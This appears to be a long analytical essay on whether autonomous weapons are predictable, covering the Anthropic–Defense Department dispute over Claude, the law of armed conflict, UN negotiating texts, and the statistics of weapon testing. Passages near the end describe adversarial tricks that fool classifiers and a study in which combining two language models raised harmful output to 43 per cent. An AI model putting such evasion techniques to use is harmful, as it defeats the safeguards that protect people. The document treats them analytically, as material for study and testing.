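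The drone example suggests another reply. A battalion may be more predictable than a fleet of identical machines, even if one soldier is less predictable than one machine, because soldiers' mistakes mostly do not coincide. Some do, since soldiers share orders, maps and fears. A wrong grid reference, for example, can send a whole battery's shells to the wrong place. Identical machines also have an advantage, because once engineers find a fault in one, they can correct it in all of them.

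A weapon can be predictable to its user without being predictable to the enemy. This matters because some people object that armies want to be unpredictable, since a weapon that surprises the enemy is harder to evade. A munition could, for example, fly a random track inside a box that only its user knows. The user could rely on the box, the finishing time and the list of targets, even though the enemy could not tell where the munition would search next.

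Keeping the enemy ignorant for long is harder. Scharre points out that an opponent who can predict an autonomous system can trick it, and an enemy who captures one munition or watches enough attacks learns how every copy behaves. Once the enemy works out that weapon B from the previous section succeeds only in open ground, its howitzer crews will park among trees, and the user will be able to predict only that the weapon will fail. New software might restore the surprise, but it would also make the user's own experience out of date.

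Cheap weapons may also be worth using even if they often fail. Suppose a $2,000 drone hits four times in ten and a $100,000 missile hits nine times in ten. Each hit then costs $5,000 with drones and about $111,000 with missiles, so a commander with plenty of drones can tolerate many misses. The commander still relies on a prediction that about 40 per cent will hit and that the failures will not all come at once. The calculation also assumes that a miss wastes only the drone. A low price is a much weaker justification when drones hit the wrong thing than when they crash in empty fields. If 1,000 drones miss 600 times, and one miss in a hundred strikes a friendly vehicle, the army loses six vehicles in exchange for 400 hits.

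Finally, a state that waits for predictable weapons may fall behind one that does not. Scharre grants that a country fighting for its existence can reasonably take bigger risks. Ukraine is in that position and still defended the predictability requirement at the UN. A state can also use a weapon early in the few conditions where its behaviour is well understood, or keep a person in a nearby vehicle to approve targets over a short-range radio link that resists jamming, as Scharre proposes. Russia's V2U, which can attack where jamming prevents radio control, suggests that at least one army does not want to depend on such links.

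An armed force can follow strict safety rules and still use dangerous equipment. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts, however, that many armies could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons.

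### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, partly over how reliable AI has to be before a weapon can depend on it. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks).

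According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the defence department's work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

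In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" (Amodei, 2026). But he said that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that supplying the systems for this use would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

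The statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the models fall. It also covers only general-purpose models, so little of it applies to a Phalanx or a classifier built to recognise howitzers. In a January email to the department, quoted by the court, Amodei based the restrictions on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". That is closer to an argument about predictability than about reliability.

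The department's public case was mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later, he wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

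Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic doubted how its model would behave inside a weapon, but Emil Michael, a senior official in the department, defended the designation in a memorandum by questioning whether the supplier itself was predictable. He warned that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable or alter it in the middle of an operation. The department, he argued, would then be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

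On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change on its own. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. These findings address Michael's fear of sabotage but not Amodei's doubts about weapons, because a model that never changes can still make mistakes in surroundings where nobody has tested it.

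A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case about a parallel designation under another law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that two of the three judges held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. One of the two, Gregory Katsas, had said at a May hearing that there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

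The August ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided the other case. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

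## What the law requires a commander to foresee

A commander who accepts the military risk of an unpredictable weapon must still obey the law of armed conflict. Its main rules on attacks require commanders to judge in advance whom and what an attack will harm, which they can do only if they foresee its effects to some extent. The law has no rule that a weapon must be predictable.

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that the United States has not joined. Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the State Department, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality still bind the country as customary law, the practices that states follow because they consider them obligatory. These duties fall on people, who cannot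 pass them to a machine. The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed on this in its December 2025 text.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a howitzer nearly always qualifies by its nature. A bridge or a phone mast qualifies only while its location, purpose or use gives it military importance. If an army moves ammunition across a bridge on Monday but only refugees cross it on Tuesday, an attack that was lawful when planned may be unlawful when carried out.

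A commander attacking a howitzer mainly has to foresee whether the weapon will recognise one, but a commander attacking a bridge also has to foresee how the enemy will be using it when the weapon arrives. Even with a howitzer, the crew complicates the decision, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A classifier receives much the same image of the gun whether its crew is loading it or standing beside it with raised hands.

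If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a school bus, for military purposes, the attacker has to presume that the target is civilian. The Protocol doesn't specify numerically how much doubt triggers this presumption, but someone has to set a numerical threshold for the howitzer munition, which dives at any object that scores above it. Whoever sets the threshold at 0.8 rather than 0.9 accepts more doubt on the commander's behalf.

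Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on the commander's forecast, not on its outcome. The commander has to estimate how many civilians will be near the target, what the warhead will do to them and to the buildings around them, and how much the strike will help militarily. The military advantage can also change quickly. Destroying a howitzer that is about to shell infantry crossing a valley helps more than destroying it after the infantry has crossed.

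Civilian harm is harder to estimate when a weapon chooses its own target, because an average over the possible strike locations can hide severe harm at one of them. Suppose a howitzer is equally likely to be at any of twenty places in the search box, of which nineteen are empty fields and one is a village square where a strike would kill about ten civilians. The expected harm is half a death, which a commander might well accept to destroy a howitzer. But a commander who knew that the howitzer was in the square might have to call off the strike. The Protocol doesn't settle whether "an attack" means the launch or the strike. The average might be enough if it means the launch, but if it means the strike, the commander has to rule out the square. Redrawing the box to exclude the village avoids the problem, but leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the howitzer is outside the box.

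The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A pilot can often verify a target by looking at it, but the user of a munition with no data link has to rely on the classifier and on whatever was known before launch. If a supervised weapon is available and could do the same job with less danger to civilians, the duty to minimize civilian harm is a reason to use it.

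Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can do this with a munition that is out of contact, but that alone does not make the munition unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. Unlike a shell, which usually lands within a minute or two at a chosen place, the howitzer munition may strike fifty minutes after launch at a place that nobody selected. Before launching it, the commander therefore has to foresee the developments that would otherwise have led somebody to call off the attack, such as a family returning to a farmhouse.

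### Trumbull's layers of uncertainty

Trumbull divides the uncertainty facing the user of an autonomous weapon into layers. One layer is whether the weapon will identify its target correctly, for example by telling a tank from a school bus. A weapon trained on artificial data can perform slightly differently in new surroundings. This layer is relevant to the presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify targets.

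A weapon that keeps learning after activation is harder to predict, because it may change its behaviour without human input. The commander's forecast then relies on tests done before the weapon changed. States can avoid this problem by locking the software before launch, as with the howitzer munition. Under the December text of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Read literally, this would still allow some learning. For example, a munition could keep to the same target type, area and time limit while its classifier gradually came to accept different objects as howitzers.

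The remaining layer concerns when and where the weapon will strike, which may be hours or days after activation and miles from the launch point. Trumbull imagines a munition that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. If it finds one in an open field where fighting is under way, civilians are unlikely to be nearby. If it finds one driving through a town, the strike could kill many civilians, and a user who is not monitoring the munition may not know they are there. Tanks almost always remain military objectives, so this layer causes little difficulty for distinction here, but it causes much more for proportionality, because the commander has to weigh the harm from a strike without knowing what will be around the target.

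### Whether reasonable judgement is enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks that some weapons leave too much uncertainty for anyone to use them lawfully. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used in ways that prevent people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects, mainly because such weapons are likely to have indiscriminate effects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

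Trumbull does not discuss this proposed ban, but his account of the law contains the usual reply to it. Uncertainty is normal in war. Circumstances can also change while a long-range conventional missile is in flight, and nobody considers such missiles unlawful for that reason. The law requires commanders to make reasonable decisions in good faith, based on the information they have or reasonably should have. They are not liable for every civilian death. If a commander has good grounds to believe that a village is empty, but a family has secretly returned, a strike that kills the family may still be lawful, though tragic.

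The ICRC does not demand certainty, as the word "sufficiently" shows, so this objection, though sound against such a demand, does not apply. The objection is also a reason to excuse a commander whose reasonable forecast turns out to be wrong, but not one who made no forecast. Suppose one commander launches a munition with a known error rate over fields that a drone photographed half an hour ago. Another sends Trumbull's munition over a city for a day without finding out who lives there. Neither is certain what will happen, but only the first has made an estimate that a reasonable person could defend. The second cannot plead ignorance, because the standard includes information that the commander *should* have had.

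The comparison with long-range missiles is similarly limited. A missile's user is uncertain about only one place for the length of the flight, and can study that place beforehand. Missiles are therefore a good precedent for a munition that searches a small area for a short time, but a poor one for a munition that searches 100 square miles for a day.

At the UN talks in September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security said in a joint statement that predictability is an "implicit operational necessity" rather than a separate legal requirement, according to a United Nations transcript. They reasoned that the rules on precautions and proportionality presuppose that attackers can foresee effects. The rules require attackers to foresee enough to judge the harm, but not everything a weapon does.

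The demand that people be able to *explain* the effects is harder to derive from the rules on attacks. If Wood is right that users need to know when a weapon works rather than why, a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without an explanation. During the same talks, Pakistan justified explainability on different grounds. It argued that human judgement about effects depends on predictability and reliability, while traceability (being able to reconstruct what a system did) and explainability make it possible to investigate an attack and hold individuals accountable.

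People also disagree about whether a new ban is needed, given that the existing rules already cover each attack. With a ban, designers and buyers would at least know in advance what to avoid. Opponents could answer that the same munition may have unforeseeable effects in a town and easily foreseeable ones in an empty desert. The ICRC's wording would still let an army use the munition in the desert, because it covers how an army uses a weapon as well as the weapon's design.

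### How limits reduce what a commander has to foresee

A commander can restrict what a weapon is able to do instead of trying to predict everything it might do. The ICRC has proposed legal limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and on what scale. These limits largely match the four restrictions that the GGE on LAWS listed in December 2025, which cover target types, duration, area and number of attacks.

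Limiting both the duration and area of a search can greatly reduce what a commander has to foresee. A rough measure of this is the area multiplied by the time. Trumbull's munition searches 100 square miles (about 259 square kilometres) for 24 hours, or about 6,200 square-kilometre-hours. The howitzer munition searches 30 square kilometres for 40 minutes, or 20 square-kilometre-hours. By this measure, Trumbull's commander has about 310 times as much to foresee.

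The measure leaves out who is in the area, which matters at least as much. A 24-hour search spans residents' whole daily routine, including the school run, the market and the drive home from work. A 40-minute search can avoid all three. Trumbull suggests that a munition that sometimes mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles be flown at night and kept away from schools. Using such local knowledge may protect more civilians than reducing the search area.

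Tighter limits do not always hinder the attacker much. The howitzer munition can scan only 20 square kilometres in forty minutes, so reducing its box from 30 square kilometres to 20 would not reduce the ground it searches. The user would have to choose which third to leave out, and could leave out the part with the villages. In other cases tighter limits do hinder the attacker, because a commander who does not know where the enemy's guns are may need a large box to find any.

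Restricting a munition to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, removes another uncertainty, because the commander no longer has to foresee how the enemy will be using a bridge or a phone mast. The December text recommends restricting these systems to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but does not specify whether a bridge that the enemy is using would count as one. If it would, much of the uncertainty would remain.

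A limit on the number of attacks matters because errors accumulate and because each strike changes the situation for the next. If each attack has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a civilian object and the errors are independent, ten attacks carry about an 18 per cent chance of at least one such error. After a strike, neighbours come to help, ambulances arrive and vehicles flee along roads that were empty at launch. If the weapon can attack only once, people can look at the result before deciding whether to send another. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a week of debate in September, an observer delegation asks for this limit to be returned to the list in the UN text, so later drafts seem to have dropped it.

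None of these limits improves the weapon's ability to identify its target. A munition that confuses school buses with howitzers is more dangerous in a small area that contains a school bus and no howitzers than over a large desert. The limits help most when the commander knows enough about the area to set them sensibly.

### The wording in the UN talks

Under an early version of the group's text, states would ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The group later deleted this provision. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore it, arguing that control over the use of force means little without those four qualities.

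By December 2025 the text of the GGE on LAWS instead contained two provisions about anticipating effects. One prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The other recommended that users be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. This kept predictability in substance, since to anticipate an effect is to predict it, but dropped the other three terms. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) covered an online consultation in January at which participants complained that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

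The prohibition was also contentious because the Protocol already bans attacks whose effects cannot be *limited* as it requires, and the new text added the word "anticipated". In September the United States said that it could work with both ideas but would not support a new prohibition on something that existing ones already covered. Panama wanted to keep the paragraph because it thought the text merely put into effect the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The two states broadly agreed about what the law already prohibits but disagreed about whether restating it in new words would change it.

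The missing terms returned in the draft for the September session. In August the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed removing the qualifier "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and requiring the weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. He acknowledged that the terms remained a problem for some delegations but said that for others they were "a crucial condition for the lawful use" of these weapons.

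The United States raised the most basic objection, according to the same United Nations transcript. It said that the law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and that it had serious concerns about the paragraph with the four terms. It proposed instead that states test how reliably a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, so that people could understand the likely effects and comply with the rules on attacks. This would tie understanding to a legal purpose but replace predictability with reliability. A reliable weapon can still fail in ways that its user cannot foresee, as in the earlier example of weapons A and B.

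Russia objected that nobody had made clear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant in practice. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. Turkey objected that the text lacked the qualifier "adequately". It argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and that the unqualified text might seem to require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system.

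Britain and Australia also wanted a qualifier. In a later United Nations transcript, the British delegation said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It proposed "sufficiently predictable" and preferred the phrase "anticipated effects". It also suggested dropping "traceable", which in technical usage concerns the data and logic behind a system's outputs and so overlaps with "explainable". Australia could accept the chair's text. It wanted enough predictability to inform human judgement and to keep a weapon's effects within the law.

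Ukraine and Mexico supported the chair's wording without asking for a qualifier. Ukraine called the requirement common sense and said that predictability and reliability help users comply with the law and balance humanity against military necessity. Mexico said that predictability, explainability and traceability provide a basis for human control and accountability. It also wanted testing in conditions as unpredictable as combat.

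Australia's version seems the most useful, because it gives "adequately" a meaning. A weapon that makes one mistake in ten might be predictable enough in a desert with no civilians, but nowhere near predictable enough beside a village. Without a qualifier, the requirement would prohibit every weapon or, more probably, have no effect because everyone would ignore its literal meaning. But each state would decide for itself what is adequate, and a state that wanted to use a weapon would have an incentive to set a low standard.

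The revised draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to the deletion, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft also restored a qualifier in at least one place, with the phrase "adequately reliable manner". A speaker from Nottingham University complained that the standard this set was unclear, and suggested defining predictability as reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". That definition would help with a weapon in familiar surroundings, but it leaves open how much commanders must do to find out what conditions the weapon will face.

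The draft also now required only that people *can* understand a system, because, as the chair explained in the morning's United Nations transcript, it is hard to ensure that they actually do. A manual that a trained user could follow might satisfy the new wording even if the soldier who launches the weapon has never opened it.

Sri Lanka was more worried about the words "as feasible", which the draft had added to a paragraph on the factors people consider when exercising judgement. It feared that armies would treat control as optional whenever fighting became intense. The Protocol also uses "feasible", but only for precautions such as verifying a target. The ban on disproportionate attacks has no such exception, so a commander may not attack merely because it is unfeasible to estimate civilian harm.

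The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after further changes. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said the measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people can understand "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances. His summary shows that states agreed on this requirement, but it does not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, so it does not establish whether those words remained in the report after the last day of negotiation.

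The legal weight of the adopted text is also disputed. Shortly before its adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to human judgement and control set no new legal standards, as another United Nations transcript shows. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took a similar view but considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

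In November, the review conference decided to spend two years drafting an instrument but did not settle whether any new rules will be binding. Most states went into the conference favouring a binding agreement, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to every attack with an autonomous weapon.

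## Why behaviour in the field is hard to predict, and what testing can show

Before a launch, a commander's estimate of what a munition will do rests mainly on how other copies performed in tests. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the attack differs from those tests. The surroundings may be different, the enemy may try to fool the weapon, other machines may affect it, and some software changes during use. A weapon can also report high confidence when it is wrong, which makes the mismatch harder to notice.

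### Changed surroundings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. A long barrel suggests a howitzer in any setting, but if most howitzers in the training pictures stood on snow, a classifier may also rely on white ground and miss howitzers on grass.

Field tests can hide this problem or even add to it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that learns from pictures of many climates but is field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Its developers keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests, which may make it worse in the tropics even though its training included tropical scenes. They won't find out, because they never test it in the tropics.

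Repeated adjustment also inflates the test score. Suppose developers build twenty versions of a classifier, each of which would correctly classify 90 per cent of all relevant pictures, and test every version on 200 pictures. Luck typically moves each score by about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score about 94 per cent. Developers who keep that version and report its score overstate its accuracy by about four points, even if the surroundings stay the same. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version on new pictures.

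Small, unintended changes in test conditions can reduce a system's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for two standard collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. On the new pictures for ImageNet, the larger collection, classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The paper concludes that this happened because the new pictures were unintentionally slightly harder, and not because researchers had tuned models against the old test pictures for years. Classifiers have improved since then, and the photographs showed everyday things, so the figures do not carry over to a weapon in 2026. Still, the researchers were trying to reproduce the same conditions and did not quite manage it, and an army moving from a test range to a war has far less control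 over conditions than they did.

A classifier can also become less reliable when the vehicles look the same as they did in the tests but their proportions have changed. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of howitzers and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for howitzers. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99 per cent of the vehicles it identifies as howitzers are howitzers. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a howitzer, it will pick out on average 0.9 howitzers and 0.99 other vehicles per hundred, so more than half of its identifications will be wrong.

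### Confidence in wrong answers

A target-recognition program can perform badly in new conditions and still report high confidence. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported a talk by Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force major general, about an experimental program that did so. The program first used data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

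The story is about an experiment, though it is often told as a weapon's failure in the field, and Simpson's figures were rough. Still, they show how harmful false confidence can be. On the Brier score used earlier, a forecaster who says 0.9 when the true chance is 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61. Someone who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would get a much better score of 0.25.

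Guo, Pleiss and colleagues explained part of the cause in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Training usually penalises a classifier by the negative logarithm of its confidence in the correct category. In the earlier example, raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 gave a confidence of 0.84 in "howitzer". If the object is a howitzer, the penalty is 0.17. Doubling the raw numbers to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the penalty to 0.02, but the ranking is the same and the classifier is no better at recognising howitzers. Once a large network gets nearly all its training pictures right, further training can keep reducing the penalty by enlarging the raw numbers. Its confidence on new pictures then rises faster than its accuracy.

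Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction works well. Developers divide all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled pictures kept out of training. Dividing by 2 would turn 4, 2 and 1 into 2, 1 and 0.5 and lower the confidence to 0.63. But the right constant depends on the pictures, so one chosen for oblique views might have done little to correct the Air Force program's confidence on pictures taken from directly overhead.

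For the howitzer munition, a high attack threshold therefore protects civilians less than it appears to. It filters out misclassifications with low confidence scores, but a school bus that resembles the howitzers in the training data in some irrelevant way can still score 0.95.

### Enemies and other machines

An enemy can look for ways to make a classifier misidentify an object without changing the object in any way that matters. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little more like an 8. A Tesla that was steering itself accelerated towards 85. In another experiment, an object-recognition program identified an apple as an iPod because it had a paper label reading "iPod". Similarly, a soldier might get a bomb past an explosive-clearing robot by writing "soccer ball" on the bomb.

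A failure rate measured in tests is a poor guide to how a system will perform against deliberate deception, because an enemy, unlike the weather, can choose the conditions that make it fail. For example, tape in the right place can make a system misread a speed sign. Hardly any signs have such tape, so a random sample of a million might not reveal the weakness, and testers would correctly report that it almost never matters. But an enemy who knows about the weakness can put tape on every sign. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but they learn only about the tricks those people think of.

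Automated systems can also cause failures together that none of them would cause alone. One system's output becomes another's input, and the second system may not have been tested on inputs like that. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with two language models. Attackers got harmful output less than 3 per cent of the time when they used either model alone, and 43 per cent of the time when they combined the two. The experiment involved deliberate attacks and did not test military systems, so the 43 per cent figure does not estimate how often such systems fail by accident.

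In a military version of the problem, one program plans supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance for the same operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans are based on different positions for the same troops. Staff officers drawing up these plans would probably have noticed the discrepancy when they talked to each other, though those conversations no longer happen if a fourth program merges the plans.

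Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impossible. Ten connected systems with four settings each have 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, combinations. Engineers often settle for covering every pair of settings at least once, which takes only a few dozen tests. This works if failures come from one or two settings at a time, but Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has established that this is true of failures in teams of AI agents.

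### Software that changes during use

Locking the software before launch stops a munition's classifier from learning in use, but many newer command programs keep notes from one session to the next and consult them later. These notes change what the program does even though its code and trained weights stay the same. Richard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dabas and colleagues changed the contents of an agent's memory, kept its surroundings and tools the same, and compared it with a copy that had no memory. Dabas and colleagues could trace differences in the agent's behaviour to the contents of its memory.

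Suppose such a program maintains a map of the ships in an area. An officer taking over the watch inherits both the map and the program's guesses from the previous watch, perhaps with nothing to distinguish guesses from sightings. A wrong guess on Monday can affect what the program looks for on Thursday. By then the program is in a state the test team never saw, although its version number has not changed.

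Developers also change software on purpose. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts military hardware, which armed forces buy over decades, with patches that arrive every few weeks or months and AI models that can change within hours. Fast updates let an army respond to new enemy tactics, and experience in Ukraine suggests that this matters. But they also leave weapon crews less time to gain the familiarity that Wood recommends.

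### UNIDIR's "known unknowns"

Holland Michel argues in a UNIDIR report (2021) that some failures of autonomous systems are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. The systems need sensor data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers worked with, but each of these conditions regularly fails in war. The resulting failures are impossible to anticipate because dust, damage, deception and unfamiliar objects can combine in too many ways to list. People can therefore know that a failure will come without knowing what it will be, which makes it a "known unknown".

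Popular Science reports that at a sales demonstration in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company presented an algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A tester checking whether it confused lorries with tanks would have had no particular reason to look for this error.

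Ordinary software can also fail in ways nobody foresaw, as it did when the F-22s shut down at the date line. Holland Michel therefore went too far in calling autonomous systems "unique" because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable"; the difference is one of degree. Engineers can usually find and correct an ordinary software fault once it has appeared, but a trained classifier that confuses people with trees has no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining it to remove one confusion may introduce others.

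Testers can estimate how often unforeseeable kinds of failure will appear, even if they cannot describe them in advance. In a method devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, testers sort the failures into types and count the types that occurred exactly once. Dividing that count by the number of trials gives the rough chance that the next trial will produce a new type. If 2,000 trials produced six types of failure that occurred once each, the chance is about 6 / 2,000, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about three in 1,000 launches would fail in a way not seen in the trials. The estimate assumes that the launches take place in the same mix of conditions as the trials, so in a war it is more likely to be too low than too high.

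### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a munition passes *n* trials without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 in all, and if two fail, about 6,300.

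The 95 per cent means that a weapon with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. An army that tests twenty designs this bad may well accept one of them. The figure does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the weapon is good enough.

A classifier can run through three thousand recorded pictures overnight, but it is much harder to run that many trials of a whole weapon that flies, searches and dives. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, where a purely physical system might need few test conditions. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator. If the simulated fog differs from real fog, even three million runs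 without a failure will not show what happens in real fog.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials came from thirty flights, each with a hundred passes over a target. Passes on the same flight share the weather, the light and the camera, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of passes per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Even a low correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 10.9, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

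The error rate also depends on what counts as a trial. If the munition examines 200 objects on a flight and wrongly attacks one object in 1,000, the chance of a wrong attack is 18 per cent per flight when it finds no howitzer first. The commander needs the figure per flight, but a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the much lower figure per object.

The bound applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled, in the same proportions. Suppose a munition always fails in fog, and fog occurs in one test run in 5,000. There is about a 55 per cent chance that 3,000 runs will include no fog and so miss the fault. If the munition is then used in a country with fog on one day in ten, it will fail on one day in ten. Testers can avoid this by setting a separate requirement for each combination of conditions, but four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and three levels of light make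 36 combinations, which would need 108,000 trials without a failure. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly across them gives about 83 each, enough to show only that the failure rate in each combination is probably below 3.5 per cent.

Testers who understand how a weapon works can look for the conditions most likely to make it fail, rather than trying as many conditions as possible. If they know that a classifier relies on shadows, they can test it mostly in flat light, such as under an overcast sky. They can also skip conditions they believe make no difference, although they may be wrong. A record without failures is most convincing when the testers were trying hard to make the weapon fail.

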